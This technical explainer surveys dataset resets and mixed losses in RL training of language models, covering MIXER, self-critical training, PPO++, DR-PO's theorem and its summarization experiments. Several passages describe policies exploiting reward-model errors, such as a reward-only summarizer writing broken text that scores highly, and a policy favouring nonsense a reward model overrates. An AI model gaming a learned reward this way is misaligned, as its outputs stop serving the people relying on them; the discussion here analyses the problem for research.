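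In translation, scheduled sampling alone achieved about 80% of MIXER's gain, so most of the benefit may have come from training on words the network itself generated. On headlines, scheduled sampling made results worse, and only MIXER, which uses a reward, improved them. But some of that improvement was specific to the score used as the reward. MIXER trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 from cross-entropy training alone, while MIXER trained on BLEU scored 9.32.

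None of these numbers shows whether the moving cut helped. Rennie and colleagues, then at IBM, tested this on captions and found that it didn't. When they started from a network already trained with cross-entropy, they could apply the reward to whole captions from the start of reinforcement learning, which was faster and scored as well or better. This is compatible with the earlier failures if those runs started from an untrained network, as Ranzato and colleagues' wording suggests. A pretrained captioner already gets partial reward for most of its attempts, so a human prefix does little to reduce the search.

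Their method, self-critical sequence training, also replaced MIXER's learned baseline with the score of the caption that the current model produces when it always picks its most likely word. When both methods kept the moving cut, CIDEr rose from 90.9 with cross-entropy to 104.9 with MIXER and 106.3 with the new baseline. According to *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021), self-critical training became the standard for captioning and spread to summarization and speech recognition. Nearly all reinforcement learning for language models still follows MIXER's order of training, with human text first and reward second. MIXER's backward schedule fell out of use for a while, but returned when large models were trained on problems on which they earned no partial credit.

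### Adding a likelihood loss to the reward

Once training no longer needed the moving cut, human text could enter through a separate loss. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, combined two losses for each article:

L = γ L_RL + (1 − γ) L_ML

For L_RL, the network writes a summary from the bare prompt and is scored by ROUGE relative to the self-critical baseline. For L_ML, it predicts each word of the human summary by teacher forcing. No RL episode starts from a human prefix, so the combined objective involves no resets. The weight on L_RL, γ, is 0.9984. Because γ also corrects for the different sizes of the two losses, this high value does not necessarily mean that the human text has almost no role.

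People then rated summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary. The ROUGE-1 scores, which count single words instead of pairs, come from the full test set.

| Training loss | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE score but by far the worst prose. One of its summaries, of a motor race, ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and still scored higher than the other two models' readable versions. Adding the likelihood loss made the text readable again but lost about half of the ROUGE gain. The KL penalty now serves much the same purpose, but it keeps the policy close to a reference model trained on human text rather than to the text itself.

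The mixed loss helped less in translation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a model trained first on likelihood, then on a reward plus a small likelihood term. Google sampled 15 translations of each sentence and subtracted their average score from each translation's score as a baseline, much as GRPO does. BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 for English to German. Human raters, who scored 500 French translations from 0 to 6, gave an average of 4.46 before the reward step and 4.44 after it. Google left the step out of its experiments on production data because the step seemed to raise BLEU without improving the translations.

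Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, also combined likelihood and reward training, using transformers. They tried likelihood weights from 0 to 0.9, and 0.3 worked best. Likelihood training scored 24.29 BLEU on Chinese-to-English translation, reward training 24.72 and the combination 25.04. Adding text that existed in only one of the two languages raised the score to 26.13 without reward training. They also found that a learned baseline made no difference, perhaps because the pretrained model concentrated its probability on so few translations that a single sample was representative.

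The best mixture also depends on the reward. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) used the same formula as Paulus and colleagues and found that replacing ROUGE with a more sensible measure of quality improved the summarizer and lowered the best value of γ. A recent descendant of these mixtures, *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), uses one likelihood loss throughout and varies only the data, which include the model's own successful answers.

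### Training on the prefix or only starting from it

MIXER and a pure reset can begin from exactly the same human words but learn different things from them. Write y\* for the human text, t for the cut point and y for the words the model writes after it. For one episode, MIXER minimises

−Σ_{i ≤ t} log π(y\*ᵢ | x, y\*₁, …, y\*ᵢ₋₁) − (r − b) Σ_{i > t} log π(yᵢ | x, y\*₁, …, y\*ₜ, yₜ₊₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

A pure reset drops the first sum, so the human words serve only as context. Chang and colleagues' PPO-based method is a pure reset in this sense, although they group it with scheduled sampling and MIXER.

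The first sum, the cross-entropy term, matters most when the model starts from the bare prompt. In the landlord example, the model wrote the eight-token human opening about once in 15,000 attempts. If the cross-entropy term doubles each token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the model writes the opening about once in 60 attempts and can then use what it has learned about continuing from there. A pure reset has no such term, so the model can get better at writing the opening only through a supervised stage beforehand, ordinary starts mixed into training, or changes to shared weights that happen to help.

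Imitation also has a drawback, because MIXER's first sum contains no reward. It raises the probability of a clumsy human opening as much as that of a good one, even when every continuation from it scores badly. A pure reset leaves the model free to open differently, which matters if the goal is to write better than the people in the dataset. Some current methods still train on both the prefix and the continuation, including *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) and *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026). The first also shortens its prefixes over time, and the second ties the strength of imitation to the size of the learning signal from the continuation.

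## How do dataset resets work in training from human preferences?

A pure reset uses stored text only as a starting point, so the model learns only from the score of what it writes next. In preference training, that score comes from a reward model, which makes mistakes. The algorithms PPO++ (2023) and dataset reset policy optimization (DR-PO, 2024) apply resets in this setting. Several researchers worked on both.

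### One model begins and another finishes

Chang, Brantley and colleagues divide the writing of each response between two models. One is the policy in training. The other is the guide, which never changes and serves only as a source of text, so it could be any available model or even a person. In PPO++ the guide writes the beginning:

1. The guide writes a complete response to the prompt.
2. The trainer cuts it at a random point and keeps the first part.
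3. The policy writes the rest, and the reward function scores the result.
4. PPO updates the policy.

A parameter β sets the share of episodes that start from a dataset prefix. In the others, the policy writes the whole response, as in ordinary PPO.

In the experiments, the guide was the supervised fine-tuned model, sampling only from its more probable tokens at each step. The policy starts training as a copy of that model, so the guide contains no information that the policy lacked at the start. But the guide keeps supplying sensible openings after the policy has begun to drift. The paper says that the mixture ensures PPO++ "never underperforms PPO", though it doesn't prove this. With β = 0.5 and a fixed number of episodes, PPO++ starts only half as many episodes from the bare prompt as PPO does.

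AggreVaTeD, an older imitation-learning algorithm that the paper adapts to language models, reverses the roles. The policy usually writes the beginning, and the guide writes the ending. The policy then learns from the guide's advantage:

A_g(s, a) = Q_g(s, a) − V_g(s)

Q_g is the expected score if the guide takes over after token a, and V_g is the expected score if it takes over one token earlier. Suppose the guide's summaries score 1.0 on average when it continues from *My landlord kept my whole deposit over a*, and 1.2 when it continues from the same text with *scratch* added. Then *scratch* has an advantage of 0.2, so the update makes it more likely.

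This ties the policy to the guide's abilities. If an unusual opening leads to an excellent summary only when a writer more skilled than the guide finishes it, the policy will learn to avoid that opening. The policy is guaranteed to do only as well as the guide, plus whatever it can gain by improving single tokens. PPO++ can in principle approach the best policy if the guide visits the states that the best policy needs. The paper also combines the two methods in D²LOLS, which runs AggreVaTeD first, then switches to PPO++.

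### DR-PO step by step

DR-PO replaces the live guide with stored responses. Chang, Zhan and colleagues begin with M pairs of responses, each with a human preference, and a second set of responses that needs no labels. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Fit a reward model r̂ to the M pairs by maximum likelihood, and set the policy equal to the reference model.
2. Draw a response at random from the unlabelled set, and a random cut point in it.
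3. Give the current policy the prompt and the prefix, and let it write to the end.
4. For each token it writes, record the state, the token, the reward under r̂ and the KL term log(π / π_ref).
5. After N such episodes, update the policy. Repeat from step 2 for T rounds.

Only step 2 differs from ordinary preference training, so a trainer can feed the recorded episodes to existing PPO code, as in the experiments. The theory instead uses a natural policy gradient, which limits how much each update changes the token probabilities.

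The theoretical version also handles the first token after the cut differently. The reference model picks it in half of the episodes and the current policy picks it in the other half. The current policy then writes the rest of the response. The algorithm keeps only that first token and the total reward of the finished response, and fits a function Q̂(s, a) to these records by least squares. Using the reference model keeps the data supplied with tokens that the current policy no longer picks. Because the reference model picks sensible tokens, DR-PO's bound has no factor of |A|², unlike the bound for expert resets in inverse reinforcement learning.

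The update then looks, in every state s, for the distribution p over next tokens that maximises

Σₐ p(a) Q̂(s, a) − λ KL(p ‖ π_ref) − (1/η) KL(p ‖ πₜ)

This is a form of mirror descent, and it has an exact solution:

πₜ₊₁(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s)^(ηλ/(1+ηλ)) × πₜ(a | s)^(1/(1+ηλ)) × exp( η Q̂(s, a) / (1+ηλ) )

The first factor pulls the policy towards the reference model, and the second keeps it near its current self. Their exponents add to 1, so they form a weighted geometric average of the two models. The third factor favours tokens that lead to higher scores. A token with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability throughout training.

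Suppose only two tokens can follow *over a*. The reference model gives *small* 60% and *scratch* 40%, the current policy gives each 50%, and Q̂ is 1.0 for *small* and 1.5 for *scratch*. With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, one update raises the policy's probability of *scratch* to 58%. If Q̂ stayed the same, further updates would bring it to 83%, because the fixed point is π_ref × exp(Q̂/λ), rescaled to add up to 1. A larger η would move the policy there faster, but λ limits how far it can go. With λ = 0, the probability of *scratch* would go to 100%.

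Later theory suggests that the pull towards the current policy matters a great deal. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem where the starting model writes an optimal response with probability at least 1/6. REINFORCE improves the average reward at every step, but it first makes optimal responses exponentially rare and then needs exponentially many steps to recover, even with exact gradients. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow the final improvement is too weak to stop the early drop in optimal responses.

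Their remedy is to keep moving the reference point of the penalty to the latest policy. They call this a "reference reset", but it doesn't involve starting from a prefix. The 1/η term in DR-PO's theory has a similar effect. The experiments use PPO's clipping instead, which is an imperfect substitute because, in Huang, Jiang and colleagues' analysis, clipping mainly limits the noise from large probability ratios and doesn't directly improve the optimisation.

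### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem compares DR-PO's result π̂ with any policy π\* that the reference model covers, whether or not π\* is the best possible. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ (√C_TR + √C_SFT) ε_reward + 2H √C_ST ε_value + 2H^(3/2) r_max log C_ST / √T + λ H log C_ST

V is the expected reward under the true human preferences, H is the maximum number of tokens, and r_max is the largest possible total reward. The policy π̂ is a random choice among the T policies that training passes through. The two ε terms shrink as the data grow:

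ε_reward ≈ κ √( log(|R|/δ) / M ),  ε_value ≈ r_max √( log(T|F|/δ) / N )

R and F are the sets of candidate reward models and value functions. The theorem assumes that R contains the true reward, and that F contains the true value function of every policy reached during training.

The first source of error is reward estimation. The reward model may underrate the responses of π\*, which makes the error depend on C_TR, or overrate those of the learner, which makes it depend on C_SFT. The constant κ measures how uninformative a comparison is when one response is far better than the other. If scores can differ by at most 1 point, κ is about 5. If they can differ by up to 5 points, people choose the better response 99.3% of the time at that gap, κ is about 150, and the number of labelled pairs needed grows nearly 900-fold.

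The second term is value estimation error, which arises because Q̂ is estimated from a limited number of episodes. The last two terms are optimisation error. One shrinks as the number of rounds grows, and the other comes from the KL penalty, which limits how much the policy can improve even when the rewards are correct.

The coverage constants are worst-case ratios:

- C_TR compares how often π\* and the reference model write a complete response.
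- C_ST compares how often they reach a given prefix and then choose a given next token.
- C_SFT compares the reference model with every policy within a certain KL distance of it, again on complete responses.

For text, C_TR and C_ST are equal. At the last position, a prefix plus its next token is the whole response, so the worst case over prefixes includes the worst case over responses.

The KL distance in C_SFT depends on the training settings. Each round can raise the policy's KL from the reference model by at most r_max/λ, so the proof bounds it by T r_max/λ at every token after T rounds. Using a smaller λ or more rounds therefore reduces the last term of the bound but makes C_SFT larger. This is consistent with a familiar problem in preference training, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality starts to fall.

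### How large the constants get

The paper describes the sample complexity as polynomial, with the number of labelled pairs and unlabelled responses growing as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall. But N counts the episodes in one round, and the number of rounds also grows as 1/ε², so the total number of episodes grows as 1/ε⁴. The appendix instead treats N as the total, and its value error has an extra factor of √T.

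With responses of 20 tokens, a maximum reward of 1, a permitted shortfall of 0.1, and a π\* that writes no response more than ten times as often as the reference model does, the paper's recipe sets λ to about 0.0007 and T to about 150 million rounds. Each round needs around 400,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof allows a KL from the reference model of up to 2 × 10¹¹ at each token. But if the reference model gives every token a probability of at least 10⁻⁸, the KL at each token can't exceed about 18 for any policy, so the restriction excludes no policies. C_SFT then covers every possible policy and can be as large as 10¹⁶⁰, and the number of labelled pairs has to grow in proportion to it.

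Part of this comes from a loose step in the proof. Applying the exact update repeatedly shows that the log-ratio at any token stays within r_max/λ, however many rounds there are. In the example, that limit is about 1,400, still far above 18. Raising λ to 0.05, the value used in the summarization experiments, still leaves the bound uninformative, because the last term alone becomes 2.3 and the best possible reward is 1.

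These are worst-case figures. Actual training is much less extreme, and the trained summarizers had a KL of about 17 from the reference model. The appendix also gives a version of the theorem that replaces C_SFT with a measure of how much the reward model's error grows away from its data. That measure could be small if the reward model generalises well, but a trainer can't calculate it in advance because it depends on the true reward.

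### Why resets still need a KL penalty

Starting from good text isn't enough to keep the policy close to text that the reward model scores accurately. The proof measures the reward model's error on complete responses that the policy writes from the prompt, and that term doesn't depend on where the training episodes began. After *My landlord kept my whole deposit over a*, the policy can find a continuation that the reward model scores too highly, just as it could from the bare prompt. It may then learn to exploit the same error without the prefix.

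The penalty limits this, but a policy with a small KL from the reference model can still write some outputs far more often than the reference model does. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) calls DR-PO's condition "local KL-ball coverage" and notes that its constant is always finite but can be exponentially large. Suppose the reference model writes a nonsense summary once in 10 billion attempts, and a policy writes it 5% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The ratio is 500 million, yet the KL is just under 1. At a penalty weight of 0.05, the penalty is less than 0.05 points. If the reward model overrates the nonsense by 5 points, the policy gains 0.25 points on average, so training will favour it.

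Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that KL regularization is too weak to prevent this kind of exploitation. They propose a variant of DPO with a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. For the nonsense summary that average is about 25 million, so even a tiny weight on the penalty rules the policy out. The amount of data their method needs depends only on how well the reference model covers the comparison policy, not on how well it covers every nearby policy. The same penalty might suit DR-PO, but their theorem doesn't cover that case.

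*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) keeps the KL version and assumes the same local coverage. It notes that the constant for local coverage is never larger than the one for global coverage, which requires the reference model to cover every policy.

### The theorem doesn't show that resets beat PPO

The theorem gives an upper bound on DR-PO's shortfall. Showing that resets help would also require a proof that ordinary PPO does worse on some problem under the same assumptions, and the paper contains no such lower bound. The reward-estimation part of the guarantee doesn't need resets. Song and colleagues prove a guarantee for ordinary preference training under the same local coverage, but they assume that the reinforcement learning step finds the best policy for the learned reward, which removes the search problem that resets are meant to solve. They also prove that DPO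 needs global coverage, so their result shows a difference between DPO and reinforcement learning, but not between DR-PO and PPO.

The bound doesn't imply an exponential saving either. The number of episodes per round grows in proportion to C_ST, which for text is the same ratio as Foster and colleagues' coverage coefficient. With a reference model that presses at random, C_ST is 2²⁰ for the 20-step lock, so the bound is no better than random search.

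Resetting produces a real saving only if the prefixes are better than the ones the reference model would write. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that the reference model wrote all the stored responses. The summarization experiments reset to human-written summaries instead, and they differ from the theory in several other ways.

| | In the theorem | In the summarization experiments |
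|---|---|---|
| Source of the prefixes | Samples from the reference model | Human-written summaries |
| Source of the preference pairs | Samples from the reference model | Public comparisons from 2020, older than the model in training |
| Shortest prefix | None (the bare prompt) | One token |
| First token after the cut | Reference model or policy, half the time each | Policy |
| KL penalty | Applies to the token being chosen | Part of the reward, so a token also pays for later drift |
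| Update | Exact, in every state | PPO on a neural network |

Resetting to prefixes of human summaries could help or hurt. People may well open a summary better than the fine-tuned model does, in which case the resets would cover good states more fully. But in the theory, the algorithm can draw fresh samples from the reference model in every round, whereas the training set has 117,000 posts and a limited number of human summaries. The theorem also doesn't cover how accurate the reward model is on text that a person began and the model finished.

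The theory and the code in the paper's appendix differ in the shortest prefix they allow. In the theory, the cut falls before the first token in one episode out of H, so the policy sometimes starts from the bare prompt. The code picks a prefix length between one token and one less than the full response. Because the main experiments used resets in every episode, the policy almost never chose the first token during training, and any improvement there had to come from weights shared with later positions.

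### A theorem for correct responses

Setlur and colleagues adapt the DR-PO proof to problems with a verifiable reward, and in that setting they do show a separation. They assume that every stored response is correct and that some optimal policy μ writes exactly those responses. At the cut, half of the episodes take the stored response's own next token, and the current policy chooses it in the rest. With π₀ for the starting model and J for the success rate from the bare prompt, their bound is

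J(π\*) − J(π̄) ≤ O( √( KL(μ ‖ π₀) / T ) + √( log(T|F|/δ) / N ) )

A program checks the answers, so there is no reward-estimation term and therefore no C_SFT. C_ST also drops out because the prefixes come from the same optimal policy used as the comparison. The only remaining coverage term is the KL between μ and the starting model, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts it took to find the stored response. For a problem that took 1,000 attempts, the logarithm is about 7.

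The published bound doesn't contain the length H, but its proof writes a sum over token positions as a single average. Restoring the sum multiplies the bound by H, but the bound remains polynomial.

To show the separation, Setlur and colleagues use essentially the two-button lock with H presses. They prove that any learner that always starts from the prompt needs exponentially many episodes in H on at least one such lock. A learner that resets to prefixes of the correct sequence needs only polynomially many.

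The learner in this proof has a correct solution and a checker that is never wrong, but preference training usually has neither. The response that a labeller preferred may be only the better of two poor ones, and the reward model that scores the new endings was trained on a limited set of comparisons.

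## What did resets gain in preference-training experiments?

Chang and colleagues tested DR-PO mainly on summarising Reddit posts. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human summaries and trained a reward model of the same size on human comparisons. They then ran PPO and DR-PO with the same settings, except that every DR-PO episode began with a prefix of a human summary. The model had already seen these summaries in fine-tuning, so the resets gave it no new text. To evaluate the trained models, they had each one summarise 600 posts from the prompt alone, and GPT-4 chose between its summary and the human one for each post.

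| Training | Win rate against human summaries | Reward-model score | KL from the reference model | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.6% ± 0.2 | −0.51 | – | 12.27 |
| DPO | 52.6% ± 0.4 | – | 37.33 | 7.93 |
| PPO | 62.3% ± 2.5 | 1.17 | 16.32 | 11.97 |
| DR-PO | 70.2% ± 1.7 | 1.52 | 16.84 | 11.90 |

The results cover three training runs per method. If the ± values are standard deviations over those runs, the 95% interval for DR-PO's lead over PPO is about 3 to 13 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.35 in reward-model score means a 59% chance that a person prefers the DR-PO summary to the PPO one. DR-PO's slightly larger KL adds only 0.026 points to the penalty at the weight of 0.05. The ROUGE-2 scores are almost equal, so starting from human-written openings during training didn't make the summaries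 noticeably more like the human ones.

GPT-4 may also prefer summaries that people wouldn't. In a sample verdict from the appendix, it chose the DR-PO summary because the human-written one was too abbreviated. Two other DR-PO summaries in the appendix nearly repeat the title of the post. The results tables don't give summary lengths, so it is hard to know whether longer summaries account for part of DR-PO's win rate.

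### News articles and dialogue

To test whether training on Reddit prefixes had taught the model to write only Reddit summaries, Chang and colleagues had the same models summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training. DR-PO beat the human summary 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% for a model fine-tuned on news summaries, 8.5% for PPO and 6.0% for DPO. If GPT-4 again judged 600 texts, DR-PO's lead over PPO is about two standard errors, and its lead over the news model could easily be chance. The ROUGE-1 scores differ more clearly (29.5 for DR-PO, 25.6 for the news model and 23.6 for PPO). The resets don't seem to have harmed transfer, and they may have helped it.

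They also trained Pythia models with 125 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on Anthropic HH, a set of dialogues in which the model should reply helpfully and harmlessly. DR-PO had the highest GPT-4 win rate at all three sizes, and its win rate rose with model size about as much as PPO's did. The paper reports these results only in a plot, with three runs per size.

### Does the gain grow with the share of resets?

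A separate test varied the share of episodes that started from a human prefix, with one training run per setting. A share of 0% is ordinary PPO.

| Episodes with a reset | Win rate | Reward-model score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.7% | 1.14 | 15.08 |
| 25% | 61.7% | 1.28 | 14.77 |
| 50% | 66.5% | 1.28 | 15.63 |
| 75% | 64.3% | 1.25 | 14.32 |
| 100% | 68.5% | 1.47 | 16.65 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that more resets are generally better, but the win rate falls between 50% and 75%. With 600 posts, the standard error of a win rate near 61% is

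√(0.607 × 0.393 / 600) ≈ 0.020

or 2.0 points. For the difference between two rows it is about 2.7 points, so a gap needs to exceed roughly 5.4 points before chance in the choice of posts becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the 50% and 100% rows are that far above PPO. The error would be somewhat smaller if GPT-4 judged every model on the same posts. On the other hand, it leaves out the variation between training runs, which was around 2 points in the main experiment.

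If the true win rate rose in a straight line from 60.7% to 68.5%, the three middle rows would be 62.7%, 64.6% and 66.6%. The measured values differ from these by at most 2.3 points, little more than one standard error. A sudden jump at 50% resets fits the measurements about as well. With only one run per row, the results can't show the shape of the curve, but they add some evidence that training only from resets beats training with none.

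### Did it matter that people wrote the prefixes?

The earlier PPO++ experiments used prefixes from the fine-tuned model and produced much smaller gains. Chang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: completing IMDB film reviews in a positive tone, writing a sentence that uses a given set of concepts (CommonGen), and summarising the same Reddit posts. The fine-tuned model's prefixes started 20% of the episodes in the first two tasks and 60% in summarisation.

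| Task and score | PPO | PPO++ | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, positive sentiment (maximum 1) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 3 |
| CommonGen, CIDEr-D | 16.91 ± 0.29 | 16.94 ± 0.53 | 3 |
| CommonGen, SPICE | 32.61 ± 0.06 | 32.75 ± 0.21 | 3 |
| Reddit, reward-model score | 6.01 | 6.11 | 1 |
| Reddit, win rate | 54.3% | 55.0% | 1 |

CIDEr-D and SPICE both compare the sentence with human ones. The IMDB result is not very informative, because PPO had already almost reached the maximum. On Reddit, the lead of 0.8 points is smaller than its standard error, even if the judge read all 6,550 test posts. When each trained model wrote eight summaries and the reward model picked the best, the gap widened to 2.8 points, with 60.3% for PPO++ and 57.5% for PPO. That gap is about three standard errors, but it still comes from one run of each method.

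Human-written prefixes may explain why DR-PO gained more with resets than PPO++ did. In the DR-PO study, the method reset to human prefixes in half of the episodes and gained 5.8 points, while PPO++ reset to model-written prefixes in 60% of episodes and gained only 0.8. The fine-tuned Pythia model also lost to the human summary on 68% of posts, so human openings could well be better than its own.

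The studies differ in too many other ways to support that conclusion. The PPO++ study used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a much weaker KL penalty (0.002 instead of 0.05). Its judge, Llama-2-13B-chat, gave GPT-J a win rate of 44.1% before any fine-tuning and 44.3% after it, although the reward-model score rose from 1.57 to 5.68. Since the judge barely separated those two models, it could easily miss a difference between PPO and PPO++. Every run in that study, including the PPO baseline, also had a likelihood loss on the human references. The baseline was already learning from human text during reinforcement learning, so resets had less to add. DR-PO's published settings include no such loss.

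There is also reason to doubt that the human prefixes worked as expert demonstrations. GPT-4 rated PPO's summaries above the human ones on 62% of posts, so late in training the resets often started the model partway through a summary worse than the one it would have written itself.

Running DR-PO three times with the same cut points, once each with prefixes from human summaries, the fine-tuned model and the current policy, would show whether the source of the prefixes matters. Neither study did this, and there seems to be no published replication of DR-PO's preference experiments on newer models. The closest match by name, *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025), uses "reset" in a different sense. Its method refills a store of training examples with a mixture of old data and fresh responses, and does not restart the model from a prefix.

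### What would count as a saving?

The theory predicts that resets save exploration, whereas these experiments report higher scores. To measure a saving, fix a score s and compare what each algorithm spends to reach it:

saving(s) = N_PPO(s) / N_reset(s)

N(s) is the number of training episodes before the policy first scores s from the bare prompt. It can instead count tokens, computing time or human labels, as long as both counts include those used to obtain the prefixes. For the 20-press lock, random search replaces PPO, and the saving is a factor of 1,048,576 / 40, or about 26,000.

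The DR-PO results give only a lower limit on how much training the resets saved. Chang and colleagues used the same batch size for both algorithms, and the resets required no extra computation. DR-PO finished at a reward-model score of 1.52, so it must have passed PPO's final score of 1.17 by the end of training. The saving at 1.17 is therefore a factor of at least 1, but it could be 1.1 or 10. The saving at 1.52 is unknown, because PPO might have needed a few more episodes to reach that score or might never have reached it.

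The figures don't narrow this down, because DR-PO's curves show reward against KL instead of episodes. For PPO++, Chang and colleagues saved five checkpoints between iterations 20 and 100, which would be enough for a rough learning curve, but plotted them against KL and perplexity, a measure of how improbable the human summaries are under the model.

Counting tokens would favour DR-PO a little more. If a human summary has 30 tokens, the average prefix has 15, so DR-PO's policy writes perhaps a third to a half fewer tokens per episode than PPO's. DR-PO doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed, since both algorithms use the same fixed reward model.

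Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) measured a saving in labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on preferences simulated by a larger reward model, and plotted the win rate against the number of labels. Their algorithm estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of 100 small networks, and requests a label for the pair of responses for which the networks' predictions differ most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate of an ordinary offline method that used 200,000, a more than tenfold saving.

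The comparison depends on whether we count labels or generated responses. The new algorithm reportedly generates about 32 responses for each label, and the offline method about four. That makes up to 640,000 responses for the new algorithm and 800,000 for the offline method, so the new algorithm used a tenth as many labels but did not generate much less text. DR-PO could show the opposite pattern, needing as many labels but fewer episodes, but nobody has published the curve that would show this.

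### Other explanations for DR-PO's gain

A human prefix might keep the text close to what the reward model can judge well. Reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar text. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced preference training on the same Reddit data in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. The training comparisons covered 47 pairings of summary sources, while the validation comparisons covered 241. Huang and colleagues attribute the reward models' lower validation accuracy to the unfamiliar pairings. In the DR-PO study, the reward model agreed with the human choice on only 66% of test pairs.

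More accurate rewards could explain why GPT-4 judged the summaries better, but they don't as easily explain why DR-PO's reward-model score rose, since that score comes from complete summaries that the policy wrote from the prompt alone. The rise suggests that DR-PO was better at maximising the learned reward, whether or not that reward was accurate. Neither study measured the reward model's accuracy on summaries with a human-written opening.

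Shorter episodes could help with that maximisation. With fewer tokens after the cut, the credit is spread over fewer tokens, so the updates are less noisy. This should work with any sensible prefix, including one generated by a model.

Resets also shift training towards later tokens. Suppose that the human and the model both write 20-token summaries, and the cut is equally likely to fall after any of the first 19 tokens. The policy chooses token 2 in 5% of episodes, token 11 in 53% and token 20 in all of them. The last ten tokens receive 76% of the training, instead of the half they would receive without resets. If the loss is an average over tokens, the final token has twice its usual weight.

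That could matter because a summary has to end properly within a fixed limit, which was 53 tokens for DR-PO and 50 for PPO++. In the PPO++ paper, one sample PPO summary breaks off mid-sentence, while the PPO++ summary of the same post ends cleanly. This is only one example, but stopping is difficult in this task. Huang and colleagues warn that the model may never learn to stop if the trainer uses the same token for "end of summary" and for padding.

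If short episodes or late tokens were the main cause of DR-PO's gain, PPO++ should have gained nearly as much, since 60% of its episodes are also short and cover late tokens. Its small gain is mild evidence against either explanation, though the differences between the studies weaken that evidence.

The sampling temperature may also help explain the gain from resets. Chang and colleagues list a single decoding configuration for all their methods, with a temperature of 0.1. Sampling at that temperature raises each token's probability to the tenth power and rescales, so a choice between two tokens at 60% and 40% becomes 98% and 2%. If they used this setting in training as well as testing, PPO would have produced almost the same summary of a post every time and learned little from comparing alternatives. The human prefixes would then have supplied most of the variety. That would have helped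 exploration, but raising the temperature might provide much of the same benefit.

### Is there a hard search to shorten?

A baseline in the PPO++ study gives the best direct evidence of how rare good responses are from the bare prompt. Chang and colleagues sampled eight summaries from the fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward-model score. This raised the average score from 5.68 to 5.98, close to PPO's 6.01. Roughly one sample in eight therefore scores about as high as PPO's summaries, so resets could shorten the search for one by a factor of about eight at most. Resets could help more when measured by win rate, which was 47.6% for the best of eight and 54.3% for PPO.

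The reset-proportion test supports the same conclusion. If only a quarter of the episodes in the lock problem used resets, the learner would need about 160 episodes instead of 40, still a tiny fraction of a million. So if resets greatly reduced search, nearly all of the benefit should appear when 25% of episodes use them. In DR-PO, that proportion produced 1.0 of the 7.8 points gained in win rate and about two-fifths of the gain in reward-model score. The results are too noisy to rule out a larger effect, but they show no sign that resets removed the need for an exponential search.

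Preference training can be a hard search in principle. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, studied online DPO, which repeatedly samples pairs from the current policy, collects preferences and retrains. They constructed a problem with just two possible responses in which every policy stays at least 1/8 of a point below the best for

T ≤ ½ exp( 1 / (8β) )

rounds, with constant probability. The reference model gives the better response so little probability that the learner may never sample it. At a KL weight of β = 0.05 the bound is only six rounds, but at 0.01 it is about 134,000. They call this kind of sampling passive exploration and put DR-PO in the same category, because its guarantee also depends on how well the reference model covers good responses. Resets wouldn't help in their example, since a response that consists of one choice has no prefix.

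Their remedy, XPO, adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference model, which pushes the policy towards text it hasn't tried. After three rounds of training with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 for the same procedure without the extra term. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. They caution that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between training runs, so the experiment doesn't establish that deliberate exploration was needed.

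Later theory is divided on the question. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) direct new comparisons to the uncertain reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. They prove a bound that is polynomial in all the parameters of a simplified problem, where each response is a single action. By contrast, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that if the learner samples from its current KL-regularised policy, its total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In experiments, this worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

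Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, studies how many comparisons it takes for a reward model to rank the best response first. If the best response always leads the others by a fixed margin, and the set of candidate rewards is well behaved and includes the true one, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. However, this measure assumes that someone can find the response that the reward model ranks highest. Resets are meant to shorten that search, so the theorem suggests that few labels can be enough to learn the reward, but it doesn't show that the search takes few episodes.

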